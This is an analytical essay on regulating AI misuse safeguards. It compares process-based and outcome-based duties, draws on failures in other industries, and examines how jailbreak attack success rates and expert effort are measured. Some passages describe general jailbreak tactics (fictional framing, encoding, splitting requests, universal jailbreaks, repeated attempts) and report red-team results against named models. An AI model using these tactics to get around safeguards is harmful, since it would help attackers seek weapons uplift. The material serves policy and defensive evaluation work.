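# Process-based and outcome-based regulation of AI misuse safeguards

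## Misuse safeguards and the kinds of rule that can govern them

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. The most capable models can write software, plan experiments and explain technical literature, and some users want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers build safeguards to refuse that help, identify the people who ask for it, or keep them from using the model. Governments have begun to regulate this work, broadly in one of two ways. An outcome-based requirement specifies a result and lets the developer choose the method. A process-based requirement, which scholars of regulation also call management-based, obliges the developer to assess risks, plan, test, document and review.

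A developer's AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in reports on their models, and the risk teams of government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that it had blocked efforts to use its models for, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

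### How safeguards work and why some risk remains

Some safeguards are built into the model itself. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training text, then train the model to refuse certain requests, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Other safeguards surround the model. Separate programs called classifiers read each request and answer, and block those that look like work on a pathogen. Staff, or another AI, review usage logs for accounts that keep probing the safeguards. The developer can also limit access, for instance by reserving the least restricted version for laboratories it has vetted. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, maps these practices and also covers the tests that developers run before release, which inform the decision to release a model and the design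 of its safeguards.

A filter blocks an answer immediately. Monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so it lowers the risk only if an alert reliably leads someone to review the account, cut off access or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of leading models, counts maintenance as a separate safeguard in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* because someone has to keep the other safeguards working as attacks change.

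Attackers get past these layers with jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker may present the request as fiction, write it in code, or split it into questions that each look innocent. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each question. Robustness is how well a safeguard works when someone is trying to defeat it, as opposed to in ordinary use. A filter might catch nearly every crude request for a pathogen recipe and still fail against someone who keeps rephrasing the request until it gets through. Developers measure robustness by red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers. They often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that obtain the prohibited help.

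Nobody has yet driven that share to zero for all attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Safeguards do get better, but they stay imperfect for reasons that better engineering only partly removes.

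An attacker can get past a strong safeguard by trying repeatedly. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer who monitors use may close the account after the tenth, which is a good reason to have several layers of safeguards. But attackers also learn from each other, and a safeguard that was good enough at release can become inadequate once someone invents a new technique. Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate work. Much of what a weapon-maker needs to know about a pathogen is also what a vaccine researcher needs to know, so the developer could shut out weapon-makers completely only by refusing vaccine researchers too.

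Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. It depends on the safeguards' robustness, but also on how many people attempt misuse, how skilled they are, and how much uplift the model gives them, meaning the extra ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it. It also depends on the obstacles that remain once someone has instructions for a weapon, such as the need for materials and laboratory skill. A weak safeguard on a model that knows little biology may leave almost no residual risk, far less than a much stronger safeguard on a much more capable model. A regulator who sets a standard for safeguards therefore has not yet set a limit on residual risk.

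### Five ways to write the duty

The National Academies advise the US government on science and engineering. Their *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies legal commands by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Ordering a factory to install a particular valve requires an action aimed at one contributor, while capping its sulphur dioxide emissions requires a result aimed at one contributor. Ordering it to run a safety management programme requires an action aimed at the whole problem, while making it liable for any accident targets a result for the whole problem.

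This gives five kinds of rule for the developer with the biology-capable model. Disclosure is its own kind because legislators use it so often. The figures are invented.

| Kind of rule | A duty it might contain | A breach | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technique | Run a specified type of filter on every biology request | The developer leaves the filter out or switches it off | How the live system is set up, over time |
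| Safeguard-performance target | Keep the attack success rate below 1% in a set test | More than 1% of attempts succeed | Test results from the system that users actually get |
| Harm target | Keep the yearly chance that the model contributes to a biological attack below a stated figure | The chance exceeds the figure | Attackers' numbers and skill, the uplift they get, and the obstacles they still face |
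| Process requirement | Assess biological risk, test the safeguards, act on the findings, review every six months | The developer skips a step or only goes through the motions | Internal records, and whether the work behind them was competent |
| Disclosure requirement | Publish a safeguards policy and report serious incidents | The developer publishes nothing, reports late or misstates the facts | The publication, and enough inside information to check it |

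Now suppose that in March a stranger jailbreaks the model and obtains usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and the developer finds out in April. Has the developer broken the law?

If a rule prescribes a filter, a firm complies as long as the filter is running. Such rules are attractive mainly because compliance is easy to prove. The National Academies note that a regulator can readily check whether a firm has taken a specified action, but the action may do little good. *From Principles to Rules*, a study of regulatory approaches to advanced AI, describes the American biosafety manual for laboratories, which even specifies where to put handwashing sinks. Unlike a sink, a filter can stop working because someone has thought of a new way around it. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define hazard levels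 for AI, partly modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and decide which safeguards each level requires. If the agencies named particular filters, they would have to keep updating the list.

A safeguard-performance target comes closer to what the regulator cares about, but the March jailbreak does not prove a breach of it either, because a limit of 1% allows some successes. The regulator would have to show that the rate in the prescribed test was too high, and that rate could vary with the testers' skill, time and money. A stricter rule could forbid any successful jailbreak. One demonstration would then prove a breach, but judging by the AI Security Institute's record, a competent tester could probably prove a breach by every developer on the market.

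Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that performance standards will often suit AI. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that such standards work only if the regulator has the capacity to specify the outcome clearly and monitor it. He expects regulators to fall back on management-based rules in many cases because AI systems vary so much in form and use. His argument is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for the biology case, where the regulator faces one hazard and a small number of developers, and where outsiders can at least attack the system and count how many attacks succeed. Coglianese himself makes an exception for systems that a regulator can observe and test independently. Regulators would still face his question, "how safe is safe enough?", which they cannot answer by counting successful attacks.

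A harm target addresses this directly, but a breach is hard to prove. If the stranger never grows anything, no harm has occurred. To show that the *chance* of harm was too high, the regulator would need an estimate based on few or no real attacks, and the developer's experts would dispute it. Legislators can avoid the need for an estimate by imposing liability once harm occurs, though the regulator must still link the harm to the model. But the penalty comes after the attack, and the National Academies' committee doubts that such penalties are enough for catastrophes, because firms may assume that they won't have an accident and bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

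Under a process requirement, whether a developer is in breach depends on how it tested its safeguards and what it did about the results. If its own testers found a jailbreak in January and nobody acted, the regulator has a case. If it tested seriously and missed the jailbreak, there is probably no breach. A law could build such a process from the steps that the AI Security Institute recommends: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and justify the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. A regulator can check that each document exists, but judging the quality of the evidence takes staff who could have produced it themselves, and Coglianese warns that without sustained scrutiny such duties can become mere paperwork. There are already signs of this difficulty in Europe. GovAI's *Managing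 Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk under EU rules. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the EU's AI Office struggles to compare their evaluations, and it can see little of how providers respond to worrying findings.

A disclosure rule requires the least of the developer. The developer breaks it by hiding the April discovery or by publishing a policy that describes a filter that never ran. It would still comply if it announced, truthfully, that its safeguards were poor, so the pressure to improve has to come from customers, investors, journalists or courts. Twelve companies had already published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A legal duty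 mainly adds a penalty for failing to disclose or for making false statements, and the regulator needs access to the company's internal information to prove that a statement is false.

The March jailbreak is therefore a breach by itself only under a ban on all jailbreaks. Under every other duty, it is at most a reason to investigate whether a breach occurred.

### Broad principles and specific rules

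People often confuse the choice between process-based and outcome-based regulation with the choice of how precise the law should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the second choice as a spectrum from specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, to principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Under a principle, the driver has to work out what compliance means, and the regulator judges it case by case. Rules give more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator who does not yet know what good conduct looks like.

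Writers have used "outcome-based" and "management-based" as names for principle-based regulation, and scholars disagree about whether the labels mean the same thing. For misuse safeguards it is better to keep the labels separate, because both process duties and outcome duties can be vague or exact. "Manage biological risk responsibly" is a vague process duty, and "repeat this test every six months and file the results within ten days" is an exact one. "The model must be safe" is a vague outcome duty, and a 1% ceiling in a named test is an exact one. Moving from principles to rules makes a duty easier to check, but it does not settle whether the regulator checks what the developer did or how well the safeguard held.

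Schuett and colleagues' advice on misuse shows that a rule can leave the choice of method to developers and still specify the result quite exactly. They want the requirements on preventing misuse to stay quite abstract for now, because the best techniques keep changing. They would not have standards bodies tell developers which practices to use, but they suggest that those bodies could set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking.

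For AI regulation generally, they recommend starting with principles, supervising closely, and adding rules as knowledge grows. The plan assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. If that stays true for long, close supervision will not happen, and letting a developer interpret a principle for itself is close to self-regulation. They see this problem and call for regulators to build capacity urgently. How much their approach can achieve depends on whether governments build that capacity.

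### Duties that mix the kinds

In practice, laws rarely use only one kind of rule. A single sentence can require both an action and a result, as in the National Academies committee's example of a duty to use protective equipment that has passed approved tests for fire and impact resistance. Suppose a law requires the developer to assess biological risk, put "robust" safeguards in place, and document the tests. Most of that is process, but "robust" describes a result, and the law doesn't specify how robust the safeguards must be. The March incident proves a breach if the regulator reads "robust" as "no known jailbreak", but it may not if the regulator reads it as "as good as the best competitors" or "supported by a reasonable written justification". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, combines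 process and result in this way.

Outcome duties can become less strict in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines data protection and financial regulation, where firms must in theory achieve set outcomes whatever the reason for failure. In practice, regulators publish guidance, and a firm that follows it can often expect only to have to correct the failure for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures when even good management can only reduce a risk. The resulting standard is close to what Reed and colleagues call due diligence, which is more than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. They find the opposite fault in the AI Act's detailed procedures. An official can confirm that a company carried out a test without assessing whether it made the model safer.

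Whether a law is labelled process-based or outcome-based is a poor guide to what a developer must do. It is more useful to ask what evidence would prove a breach and whether the regulator could obtain it. Every developer's safeguards will sometimes fail, so a failure alone does not show that the developer was careless. Regulators therefore have to work out which duties they can enforce despite such failures.

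## What outcome and process rules have achieved in other industries

Governments have applied both kinds of rule to factories, slaughterhouses, oil platforms and cars for decades. Economists have measured the effects of some of these rules, and official inquiries have explained how others failed. The evidence is uneven, mostly because process rules often aim to prevent disasters that are rare anyway.

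### When a process rule suits the problem

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out the theory that Coglianese later applied to AI. It divides what a firm does into planning, acting, and the effects of its actions on the public. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages by telling firms how to plan, telling them which equipment to use, or limiting the harm they cause.

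If a regulator can cheaply measure the effects of firms' activity, a limit on those effects usually works best, because each firm can find its own least costly way to meet it. If firms run similar operations with stable technology, the regulator can find a good technique once and require everyone to use it. Process rules are most useful where neither condition holds, because the regulator can't observe the result and doesn't know enough about each plant to prescribe a remedy. It instead requires the people who know the plant to search for hazards.

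Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show why firms may not want to search for problems. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million), so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to fix whatever the exercise reveals, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix and whose solution benefits only the public. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the exercise now has an expected loss of $100,000 and the firm would rather not do it. A duty to fix known problems can therefore reduce the number of problems that firms know about, unless the law also requires them to look.

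Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough to change what they do. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of those projects saved money. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act on the plan. A meat plant, for example, suffers little from an outbreak that nobody can trace to it. AI developers are probably in a similar position. An attack that used a developer's model would damage the developer's reputation, but most of the harm would fall on strangers, and stricter filters turn away paying customers.

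In such cases the government has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. According to Coglianese and Lazer, it needs access to the data behind the plan, staff who can tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm follows it. They also concede that the conditions that favour a process rule make it hard to enforce, because a regulator who doesn't know which technique works may not recognise good management either.

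### Pollution plans and food safety plans

During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether these laws work by comparing states, using several years of data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a production process. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compared states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different dates and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

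The comparison between states matters because pollution was falling anyway. Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Bennear's design deals with much of this problem, but it can't fully correct for plants reporting their own releases. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* also cites Bennear's study among research suggesting that the effect is hard to sustain, because some firms fix the easy problems and then treat the planning as paperwork.

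Food regulators turned to process rules because their inspectors couldn't see the hazard. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover only a few samples, and a plant may have to ship its meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant maps every stage of production and lists what could contaminate the food at each. It picks the points where it can control those hazards and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check the limit and what to do when a batch fails, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

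The department then found 10% to 60% less *Salmonella* in its samples than before, depending on the product. Illness from the seven main food-borne bacteria that the government tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that they are simple before-and-after comparisons. The department had also set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so an outcome rule, rather than the planning, may have produced some of the improvement. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

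Compliance with the planning duty was poor. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were under 1% of the plants it inspected, so the true rate may have been lower. But the department had reason to worry about the rest, because the inspectors it kept in every plant had learned to examine carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years just to review all the plans.

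The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, also had too few inspectors. It visited each fish processor once a year and examined a single product line. That line wasn't running about half the time, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

Food may have become safer even though many plants had poor safety plans. Perhaps a poor hazard analysis is still better than none, or the limits on bacteria caused most of the improvement. The figures can't establish the reason, but they do show that a regulator can have someone on site every day and still be unable to judge a safety plan.

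### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British sector of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator be required to produce a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified its installation's major hazards and has them under control. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992.

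Under the safety case regime, the operator has to convince the regulator that its plan is adequate before it may start work, whereas under many process rules the regulator has to show that a firm's plan is inadequate. According to the National Academies, specialists at the British and Norwegian regulators examine each plan closely and often help the operator strengthen it, then visit the installation for long periods to see whether the crew follows it. Both regulators maintain large expert staffs for this work. The American pipeline regulator, which finds it harder to hire such people, reviews operators' plans only after they are in use.

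It's hard to say how many lives this has saved. No British platform had another accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in the following three decades, but that is weak evidence. If such disasters would strike at random once every 30 years on average without the rules, there would still be about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of a 30-year gap. The National Academies' committee accepts that the benefit of process rules may be impossible to prove for accidents this rare. Firms also had some safety management before the law required it, so only the improvement can be attributed to the law.

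A period without major accidents can be just as misleading under detailed technical rules. American offshore regulations consisted largely of narrow, specific commands, and many observers thought they were working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Investigators criticised the regulations for neglecting dangers that arise when equipment and people interact. The government responded by also requiring companies to run a safety management system. Such a requirement can lead to what offshore workers already called "pencil-whipping", or filling in forms that have little to do with the work.

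The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the most important dangers, although preparing it had been the best chance to find design flaws that were decades old. BAE Systems had left a large share of the hazards unresolved, and neither QinetiQ nor the Ministry of Defence corrected this. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe. He recommended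 shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases".

His proposed name addresses the risk that a company required to argue that its product is safe will look for evidence that it is. An AI developer writing about its own safeguards has the same incentive, and a year without a known attack could reassure it much as 30 years of flying reassured the Nimrod's managers. A sceptical outside reviewer can correct for this only if they understand the system and can refuse approval. The Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent the failure, and an adviser whom the company pays may have reasons not to object.

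### Volkswagen's software and New Zealand's leaky homes

An outcome rule avoids some of this, because the regulator has to measure the result instead of judging a firm's management. The firm may know exactly how the regulator will measure it.

American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit and checked compliance in a laboratory, where the car ran through a fixed driving cycle on rollers. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide. The software switched the emission controls fully on for the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency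 made the violation public in September 2015, about seven years after Volkswagen began selling the cars in America.

Regulators should have been alert to this kind of cheating, because in 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled American charges that their engines passed the laboratory test but polluted more on the highway. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines this history, and the National Academies list gaming and "teaching to the test" among the standing weaknesses of performance standards. AI safeguards can have the same problem without fraud. A developer that trains its filter on a published set of jailbreaks will score well on that set and may honestly believe the filter is robust.

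New Zealand's building rules failed because nobody tested the result in time. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that described how a finished building should perform. Outer walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause damp or damage, and builders could choose how. Many chose smooth plaster-like cladding with no drainage gap behind it, often over untreated timber. Local councils approved the work, as did private certifiers who competed for builders' business. Rain got in through small cracks and the frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

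The code required the right result, but a wall that will leak in five years looks much like a sound one on the day of inspection. By the time the rot appeared, the company that built the house had often closed. The political scientist Peter May argued in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) that the system gave builders flexibility without holding them sufficiently accountable for how they used it. Parliament replaced the Act in 2004 and tightened control over builders and inspections.

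A safeguard-performance target for AI could fail in either way. Volkswagen's regulators measured emissions precisely, but under conditions that the company could recognise. New Zealand's inspectors had to approve a building before anyone could know whether it met the code. A developer's test results would likewise be poor evidence if the tested system differed from the one users get, or if an attack that defeated the safeguards came months after approval.

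### Coglianese and Crum's case for a leash

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum object to the common demand for AI "guardrails", by which they mean fixed rules that prescribe either a design or a level of performance. Such rules work when products are fairly similar and cause known problems for reasons the regulator understands. They argue that AI products are too varied and change too fast for this approach. No single design standard or test would cover all their examples of harm, which include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media algorithms that showed self-harm material to a London teenager who later killed herself, and a hiring program that favoured men.

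A fixed rule can also miss the harm it is meant to prevent. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by race from postcodes, which correlate with it. Coglianese and Crum would instead make each firm keep its AI on a "leash", their name for a process rule, perhaps with an outside auditor to review the firm's plans. They suggest that a reviewer in the Arizona case might have asked for more testing at night.

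Like Coglianese's earlier essay, this is a weaker argument against a fixed standard for a single named threat, such as help with biological weapons, than against one fixed standard for all AI. The differences between a hiring program and a self-driving car don't affect whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen. The American workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to sewage works, whereas only a few developers make the most advanced models, and they use similar kinds of safeguard. Experts can also list many of the answers that a model should never give.

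Coglianese and Crum allow for such exceptions. They would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes. They also think a regulator could require a chatbot to respond in a set way to a well-specified danger, such as by giving a crisis line number to someone who asks for self-harm instructions. But they think general-purpose models are harder to test than brakes because people use them in so many ways. This matters even when the threat is narrow, because a model that can do many things gives an attacker many ways to disguise a request.

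Attackers also adapt, which is the best reply on Coglianese and Crum's behalf. Coglianese and Lazer require both that firms be similar and that the technology be stable over time before a regulator prescribes a technique, and AI misuse safeguards do not meet the second condition. An old brake test still measures braking because icy roads do not change in response to better brakes, but a jailbreak test measures resistance only to the attacks its designers included. A good score from last year may therefore be weak evidence that a safeguard can resist an attacker today.

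This is a strong objection to a law that names a particular filter or freezes a list of attacks. It is weaker against a rule that sets a level of resistance and lets testers choose new attacks each time, because the attacks can change without a change in the law. But the regulator must then employ or supervise testers who are about as skilled as the attackers. Outcome rules appeal partly because the regulator doesn't have to judge a firm's methods, yet this one would still need scarce expertise of the kind that the American meat inspectors lacked. New attacks will also appear between tests, so someone at the company must still watch for them and respond.

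The American meat rules combine a planning duty with testing, which probably makes them a better model for misuse safeguards than either approach alone. The planning duty makes plants look for hazards that laboratories don't test for, and the *Salmonella* tests can expose a plant that has a written plan but doesn't follow it.

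## Setting a numerical target for jailbreak robustness

Testing for *Salmonella* gave American meat inspectors something to check besides a plant's paperwork. A comparable test for AI safeguards would need a pass mark, and the obvious candidate is a maximum attack success rate. Developers and researchers often publish such rates, but there is no standard way to measure them yet, as there is for blood alcohol. A clear limit would also be harder to set than a legislator might expect.

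### What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a tester has a list of harmful requests, such as questions about growing a pathogen, and a list of attacks, each of which is a way of disguising a request. The tester sends the model every combination of request and attack several times, because a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. A judge, usually another AI model, scores each answer 1 if it gives the prohibited help and 0 if it does not. With n requests, m attacks and k runs of each combination, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average score:

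ASR = (sum of all the judge's scores) / (n × m × k)

With 100 requests, ten attacks and three runs, the tester collects 3,000 answers, and 30 successes make a rate of 1%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. That probability depends on which requests the tester cares about, what the attackers can do and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each test measures it accurately. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions.

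One reason is that many researchers count a request as answered if any attempt on it succeeds, instead of averaging over runs. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that gave one jailbreak method 392 attempts per request and a rival method only one, so the reported success rates of 89% and 31% don't show which method is better. In their own experiment, they put 160 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without disguising them. They counted a request as a success if any of 50 answers qualified, and got a rate of 83%. Another team, using a different judge and one answer per request, had reported 31% for the same model and requests.

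The measured success rate of jailbreaks also depends on which requests are tested. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but they included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Counting answers to such requests as failures makes a useful model look unsafe. A developer could also lower its model's rate by adding crude requests that any model would refuse.

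The judge makes mistakes of two kinds. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the test will on average report

ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. Its labels still give attack success rates of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on each. If a statute capped "the attack success rate" without fixing the requests, the attacks, the counting method and the judge, each developer could choose a favourable combination.

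### A legal limit of 0.1% per attempt

Suppose a legislature fixes all of these and caps the rate at 0.1% per attempt. A developer runs 3,000 independent trials and none succeeds. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability of seeing no successes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n trials without a success is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials without a success a safety test needs at different rates. The table lists those numbers alongside the chance that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries succeeds at least once.

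| Limit per attempt | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Attacker's chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1% |

Under a limit of 0.1%, a patient attacker would still succeed more often than not. Reducing the attacker's chance to 1% requires a limit of 0.001%, and showing that a system meets that limit takes about 300,000 trials without a successful jailbreak. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

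The outcome also depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the developer must show compliance, a single success in 3,000 trials fails the safeguard, because the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 0.16%. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.05%, half the legal maximum, would fail this test about 78% of the time. If the regulator must show a breach with the same confidence, it needs at least seven successes. With one to six, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. More trials would narrow the range of inconclusive success rates, but they would also cost more.

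At such low rates, the judge's errors can outnumber the safeguard's real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers produces about 30 false failures in 3,000 trials, so even a perfect safeguard would appear to fail at ten times the legal limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. People can remove most of the false failures by rereading a few dozen flagged answers, but they are unlikely to reread the thousands that the judge passed. If the judge misses 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a limit of only about 0.13%.

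### Attempts that depend on one another

These calculations assume that the outcomes of different attempts are independent. They rarely are, because testers write prompts in families from shared templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

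Real attackers depart from the assumption even further. An average success rate of 0.1% over 1,000 attacks might mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that 999 attacks never work and one always does. In the second case, an attacker who reads about the working attack on a forum needs only one try. But if the developer closes suspicious accounts quickly, few attackers will make 1,000 attempts, and the per-attempt rate overstates the danger.

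A skilled attacker also learns from each refusal, so Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Kaur warns that evaluators could easily make their results look stronger by counting the prompts instead. But a single campaign can be strong evidence. If campaigns of a given kind succeed against 90% of models with inadequate safeguards and 10% of models with adequate ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds by nine to one in favour of "adequate". By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list used to distinguish a jailbreak rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts, with no jailbreaks, to provide as much evidence. If the campaigns instead succeed against 85% of adequate models, a failed one shifts the odds by only 1.5 to one. To work out how much a failed campaign shifts the odds, evaluators would have to know how often their attackers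 succeed against models of known quality, and they almost never publish this.

### Hours of expert effort

Every system that the AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. Whether attackers can find one therefore does not separate good safeguards from bad, but how long it takes them might. This makes attacker effort the main alternative to a success rate as a target, for example a minimum number of expert hours to find a universal jailbreak.

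The fortyfold difference the institute reported was between a model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and a later one that took over 7 hours. Both jailbreaks obtained answers to biological misuse requests. The expert found and used an already public weakness in the earlier model, but needed a new jailbreak for the later one. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. Times also vary greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that the institute's testers recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

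Testers who find no universal jailbreak can report only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In July, Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a lower bound on the cost. The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

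Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes is closer than measuring a success rate to the purpose of a safeguard, which is to make misuse too hard for most people who might attempt it. Effort also accounts for what attackers learn during a campaign. But it depends heavily on the attacker. When an experienced attacker at FAR.AI chose the combinations of techniques, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%.

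Definitions of a successful jailbreak also vary. Anthropic has described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as those that extract detailed, accurate information for a majority of questions in a domain. Timm and colleagues require success on 75% of requests. The AI Security Institute looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An expert who can stop after succeeding on half the questions will report fewer hours than one who has to continue.

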